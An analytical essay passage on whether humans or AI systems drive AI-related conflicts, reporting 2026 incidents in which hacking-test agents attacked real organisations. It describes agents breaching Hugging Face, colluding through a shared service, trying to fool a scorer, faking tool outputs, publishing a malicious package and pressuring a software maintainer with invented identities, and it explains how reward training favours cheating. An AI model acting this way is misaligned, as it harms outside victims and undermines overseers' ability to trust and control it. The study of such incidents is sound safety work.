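|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 51% | Intentional | 35% |
| Human | 34% | Unintentional | 37% |
| Other or unclear | 15% | Other or unclear | 28% |

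These percentages measure what researchers have written about, not how often events occurred. A danger that ten papers warn about can be counted ten times even if it has never happened. "Caused by an AI system" also includes a program that gives a biased credit score, which few people would call a conflict.

The AI Incident Database records events, mostly from news reports. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents there in 2024, 56% more than the year before. They include fake intimate images and chatbots that gave dangerous advice, as well as deliberate attacks. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. MIT also runs an incident tracker that uses a language model to sort these reports by cause, intent and severity. But the model can't add facts missing from the reports, and news stories seldom record whether a person or the AI chose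 the hostile means.

Counting incidents also gives small and large ones equal weight. Suppose criminals use AI for 99 scams that each cost $10,000, and one AI agent causes $100 million in damage without orders. People directed 99% of the incidents, but those incidents account for about 1% of the losses. It could equally be the other way around, with many minor accidents and one devastating attack by a state.

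### From past conflicts to future ones

People have directed most hostile uses of AI so far, but this record is a limited guide to the future because most past systems couldn't have carried out an attack on their own. A program that only answers questions, for example, can't break into a company's network, whatever dispositions it has.

The share of attacks that people order can change even if neither people nor AI systems become more hostile. As a hypothetical example, suppose people use AI 100 million times a year, one use in 100,000 is an attack that somebody ordered, and one agent run in 100,000 turns into an attack that nobody ordered. If agent runs became more common while total use stayed the same, there would be more attacks that nobody ordered, and the share that people ordered would fall.

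| Agents' share of all AI use | Ordered attacks | Unordered attacks | Share ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

In the first row, an agent run is already as likely to become an attack nobody ordered as one somebody ordered, even though the totals suggest that the danger comes almost entirely from people. The rate per agent run, or per hour of unsupervised work, is a better measure than the totals, but public incident databases don't record how much agents are used.

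The trend could also favour the wielder thesis. If cheaper attacks drew ten times as many human attackers, the last row would have 10,000 ordered attacks and 1,000 unordered ones, and people would have ordered 91% of all attacks. Nielsen and Huemer both give reasons to expect more human attackers. Developers might also make agents safer faster than they deploy them.

But even a large human majority would not establish the wielder thesis, because a thousand unordered attacks would still need an explanation.

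### The Argument from Human Frailty

A broader argument blames human weakness in general instead of hostility. Swoboda and colleagues found versions of it in the popular press, where critics of AI doom said the real problem was people who believed the hype, gave careless instructions or used the technology maliciously. They reconstruct it roughly as follows.

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty.
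2. Reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the threat.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

Frailty here includes ignorance, recklessness and selfishness, as well as the failings of companies and regulators, so the argument covers far more than the wielder thesis. An engineer who forgets to limit an agent's access is frail in this sense but isn't wielding the agent against anyone.

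Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise because several research groups could each act sensibly and still publish results that become dangerous only when someone combines them. A defender can reply that combining them without enough care is itself a frailty. But the premise then applies to any harm from any technology, not to AI in particular, as with the broad use of "human involvement" discussed earlier.

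The argument is useful only if its defender says which frailties matter and how to reduce them. That may require studying the same scenarios that people should neglect according to the argument's conclusion. For example, someone who wants to know how a company could carelessly lose control of an AI system has to work out what the system might do next.

Even if people cause the harm, changing people may not be the best remedy. Drivers' mistakes contribute to most road accidents, but seat belts save lives without making anyone a better driver. Similarly, changing the AI might be easier than changing the people who use it. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough, and that with a superintelligence they may get only one chance. They also point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one group of leading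 experts must be badly wrong. That disagreement is a reason to be cautious about all of these forecasts, including the pessimistic ones.

Better training, regulation and judgement would prevent many kinds of harm from AI, so the argument is partly right. Swoboda and colleagues accept this and reject only the claim that little else needs attention.

### Keeping control of what one wields

Someone who uses a weapon has to be able to direct it. At Loos in 1915, the British released chlorine gas against the Germans, and in places the wind blew it back over their own troops. The British had lost control of the gas, but it was still a weapon and not a party to the war. The soldiers Carthage had hired to fight Rome, however, became a party to a new conflict when they rebelled over their pay in 241 BC and fought Carthage for more than three years.

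The wielder thesis allows for AI that fails without any motive of its own, as the gas did. If an army's drone hit the wrong building because its camera was dirty, the war would still be between humans. But the thesis would be wrong if AI acted on its own motives, as the mercenaries did. Either kind of failure would break Zador and LeCun's promise that the robots will stay under human command.

Nielsen thinks people will readily give up control. His examples are guided missiles, trading programs and Dead Hand, a Soviet system that he says was designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the leadership was killed. In most accounts, officers in a bunker had to take the last step, so Dead Hand is a less extreme example than he suggests. He also rejects the idea that people can simply switch off a harmful AI. Society could not easily switch off Facebook either, because so many people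 and businesses depend on it.

Giving an agent more to do between approvals makes it more useful but harder to supervise. GTG-1002's software peaked at several operations a second. Even at two a second, an hour's work is 7,200 operations, too many to check in the two to ten minutes the operators spent on approval. They had to rely on Claude's summaries, which were sometimes false. If Claude had also attacked organisations that nobody had named, the operators might not have noticed.

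If a government sends an AI agent to spy on 30 companies and the agent decides by itself to sabotage another, the government can truthfully deny ordering the sabotage, but a government that did order it could issue the same denial. The victim's country has to decide whether to retaliate, and its logs may look the same in both cases.

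## AI agents that attacked without being told to

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Investigators had better evidence in these cases than a victim's logs, because the testers knew what they had asked the agents to do and had long records of what the agents did and wrote.

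### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest attack hit Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. From 7 July, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. Each agent was allowed to use only one specified weakness and was told that any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure everything the models could do.

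Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but they shared an internal service for installing software. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used that service to leave a request for help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents eventually used the service as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from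 Redwood Research.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their logs and fail any agent that hadn't used the permitted weakness. They set out to fool the scorer, and some hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents broke into the company's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

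Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The agents had also been wrong to think the scorer would check how they obtained the flag. Hundreds of them had attacked a company largely to get around that check. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set one up, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flag.

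### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack at its busiest. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
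| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the practice program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions to copy, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, came to a similar view. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

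METR's findings about motives are preliminary. Its team had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long. It delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents. METR didn't check the categories in the table closely, and it can't rule out that the model misled it. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of its motives. But these agents wrote openly about cheating and seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, which makes a hidden purpose somewhat less likely.

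Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical objections occasionally had an effect. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, after which the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered doing so.

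METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. The agents put much more effort into deceiving the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked outputs from their own tools, apparently always as small tests of a way to make cheating look legitimate.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

If the agents had a survival drive, they should have tried to protect their own runs. Yet agents volunteered for several of the group's experiments that could crash the agent running them or make it fail its task. An organiser approved one experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath".

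Organisers often recruited agents that had little computing budget left or had already seen the flag. An agent that had seen it expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did, so the value of its own task (R in the earlier formula) was close to zero. An agent with a strong survival drive would still have had reason to keep running. One agent with a very large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it seems to have gone ahead. METR couldn't confirm how those two cases ended, though it saw other volunteers crash or end their runs.

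This is fairly good evidence against a strong survival drive, and it comes from agents that weren't being tested for self-preservation. But it doesn't rule one out. METR doesn't report how many agents refused to volunteer, and those that agreed may have valued helping the group more than continuing to run. A model might also not treat the end of one run as a loss while hundreds of its copies are still running.

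The agents' wish to help each other may be a better candidate for a motive of their own. Nobody had assigned it, and one agent noted in its reasoning that helping each other wasn't in the task instructions. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training in which agents used an official tool to work together. But agents rewarded for teamwork may help each other only when they expect it to be useful, and most of those that joined the attack had more direct reasons for doing so. METR's investigation focused on one kind of task over about a week, so it couldn't show how widely the behaviour extends.

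### Three companies breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic had told Claude to break into fictional systems to find a flag, and had said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. At first, Claude attacked real systems that everyone involved believed were simulated. The three versions of Claude then responded differently to signs that the systems were real.

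In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In each run, it eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on. Anthropic says it did so because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, but the detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry after failing to raise money for a phone number it needed to open an account. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the environment was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's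 network.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. When it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise, it stopped without being asked. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This assessment is convincing for the early part of each run, because Claude was following its instructions and had false information about where it was, but less convincing for Opus 4.7 after it had recognised a real company. Even then, Claude was looking for the flag it had been told to find. Anthropic also reports that Claude never tried to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately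 escape from the test.

### An attempt to deceive a software maintainer

AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with real internet access and the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

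In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

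AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the assigned challenge and that deception was a by-product. It couldn't be sure when they understood that their actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that it had to go beyond the permitted scope. But agents also went beyond the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't fully explain their behaviour. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

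Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). This comparison is rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The figures from AISI and Anthropic don't give a general rate of attacks that nobody ordered. Anthropic found breaches in about 1 run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12. But AISI also counted attempts, and it had deliberately opened internet access in its tests. Both rates come from tests that asked agents to hack something, so they are probably much higher than the rate in ordinary office work.

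### Whose attacks they were

| Attack | Who set the aim? | Who chose the hostile means? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Hugging Face | OpenAI set the task, but the agents pursued a pass by forbidden methods | The agents | OpenAI, before it began; Hugging Face, by cutting off access |
| By Opus 4.7 | Anthropic and Irregular | They asked for a simulated break-in; Claude attacked a real company with the fictional target's name | Both companies, and Claude once it recognised the target |
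| By Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Anthropic and Irregular | They asked for a simulated break-in; Claude chose to publish the package | Both companies, and Claude when it first had doubts |
| By Anthropic's research model | Anthropic and Irregular | They asked for a simulated break-in; Claude chose a real company | Both companies; Claude did stop, but only after breaking in |
| In AISI's test | AISI | The agents | AISI, with closer monitoring; the maintainer blocked the malicious code |

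In every case, people set a task and agents harmed, or tried to harm, outsiders whom nobody had meant them to attack. The cases differ in how far the agents departed from their instructions. Claude was supposed to hack something and, at least at first, didn't know that its targets were real. That is close to a "mistake" as defined in the Google DeepMind paper on safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often knew that they had no permission, so their conduct fits the paper's definition of misalignment much better.

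The question about the aim is also harder to answer for the Hugging Face case than for the imaginary hotel agent, which pursued its owner's aim. OpenAI wanted to find out whether a model could exploit a particular weakness, but the agents were trying to be marked as having exploited it, even when they believed it couldn't be done. Passing that way would have defeated the test's purpose.

### How training rewards success by any means

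Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour because the reward usually depends on the result, and the grader may not see how the agent got it. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task that is impossible within the rules. In 990 attempts it works as intended and earns nothing. In the other 10 it looks for a way around the rules, and 4 of those succeed and earn a reward of 1. Only cheating earns a reward, so training makes cheating more likely, even though the model rarely tried it.

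Agents can learn something similar from solvable tasks. If the intended method works 50% of the time and cheating works 40%, an agent that can try only one should use the intended method. But an agent that cheats only after the intended method fails will succeed 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. Training can therefore favour an agent that behaves well until it gets stuck. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in its tests, where agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work.

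OpenAI also found real examples in training. One model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site didn't allow. It took control of the underlying machine to change the time, and received a reward for that too. Such unauthorised probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also deliberately trained that model to be persistent.

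The Decoder reported that METR had wanted independent investigators to examine, among other questions, whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. OpenAI's evidence suggests that they did, but it comes from the company's own review and METR did not check it. An experiment would be more convincing. OpenAI could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's training would leave out the impossible tasks and the rewards for cheating, and then compare how the two behaved when stuck.

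Punishing cheating works only if the grader catches enough of it. In the example, if the grader catches a share d of the successful attempts to cheat and gives them −1 instead of 1, cheating on an impossible task earns 0.4 × (1 − 2d) on average. Giving up earns 0, so cheating is still the better choice unless the grader catches at least half of those attempts. Developers could also give a reward of 0.5 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, which would beat cheating even if the grader never caught it. But the grader would have to know which tasks are impossible, and OpenAI says it can't make sure every task in a large training run is solvable.

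A disposition that comes from this kind of reward differs from a survival drive because the agent has no reason to keep running once it can do nothing more for its score. That fits the agents that sacrificed their runs in pursuit of a pass. If they had been acting on a fight-or-flight response, we would expect them to have protected their runs instead.

"Obedient" doesn't describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face well either. An obedient agent would have used only the permitted weakness and reported failure if that didn't work. These agents paid close attention to the rule, but mainly to work out how to appear to have followed it.

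The more kinds of task this disposition appears in, the stronger the case for calling it the agents' own motive. OpenAI found unauthorised workarounds in training tasks as different as completing a spreadsheet, copying software and editing a post. Nobody had told the agents to seek credit by forbidden methods. An agent needs a task before it can cheat, but the tendency to cheat can still be its own. On the broad definition used here, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack can reasonably be said to have had a motive of its own, although not a hostile one. The agents would probably have had little interest in Hugging Face if someone had told them that submitting the flag was enough.

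### Human failures and unwanted attacks

One reading is that people caused these incidents by setting the tasks, removing safeguards and configuring the tests badly. People at OpenAI also had several chances to intervene. In late May, a team noticed agents using an improvised message board and getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software service with administrator-level access. It fixed the weakness they had used and restarted the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

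AISI left internet access open without monitoring designed for the test. It also didn't tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists that omission among the possible causes. Anthropic and Irregular didn't check that their test was offline.

These failures matter a great deal for blame and prevention. OpenAI was responsible for the agents getting out, but nobody directed them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI also didn't attribute the incident to human error alone. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop reports that the company considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

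On the other reading, these attacks fall outside the view that conflicts involving AI are driven by the people who use it, because no person wanted them. That is true of the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents weren't acting for any human enemy of the company, and of AISI's case. Anthropic's incidents are weaker examples, because people had asked for a hacking attack and the agents carried it out in the wrong place.

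The agents chose targets, divided up the work and searched for ways around Hugging Face's defences, and the company had to respond much as it would have to a human attacker. A defender of the thesis could answer that these were accidents and not conflicts, like the chlorine that blew back over British troops at Loos. That comparison leaves out an important difference, since gas doesn't look for another route when something blocks it.

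A better answer is that the thesis is about serious conflicts, and these attacks did limited damage. They show that agents can start hostile acts that nobody ordered, but not that agents would fight to keep what they gained or resist people who tried to stop them. METR's investigation didn't cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

In later tests, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their ExploitGym task. This supports the view that the human decision to run the models without these safeguards was a major cause. It also suggests that the models' disposition to attack such systems is less persistent than the range of training examples implies.

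Even a hundredfold improvement in safeguards may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, about 20 would be expected to succeed. If safeguards reduced the chance to 1 in 100,000, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one agent succeeded, and that agent could tell the others how.
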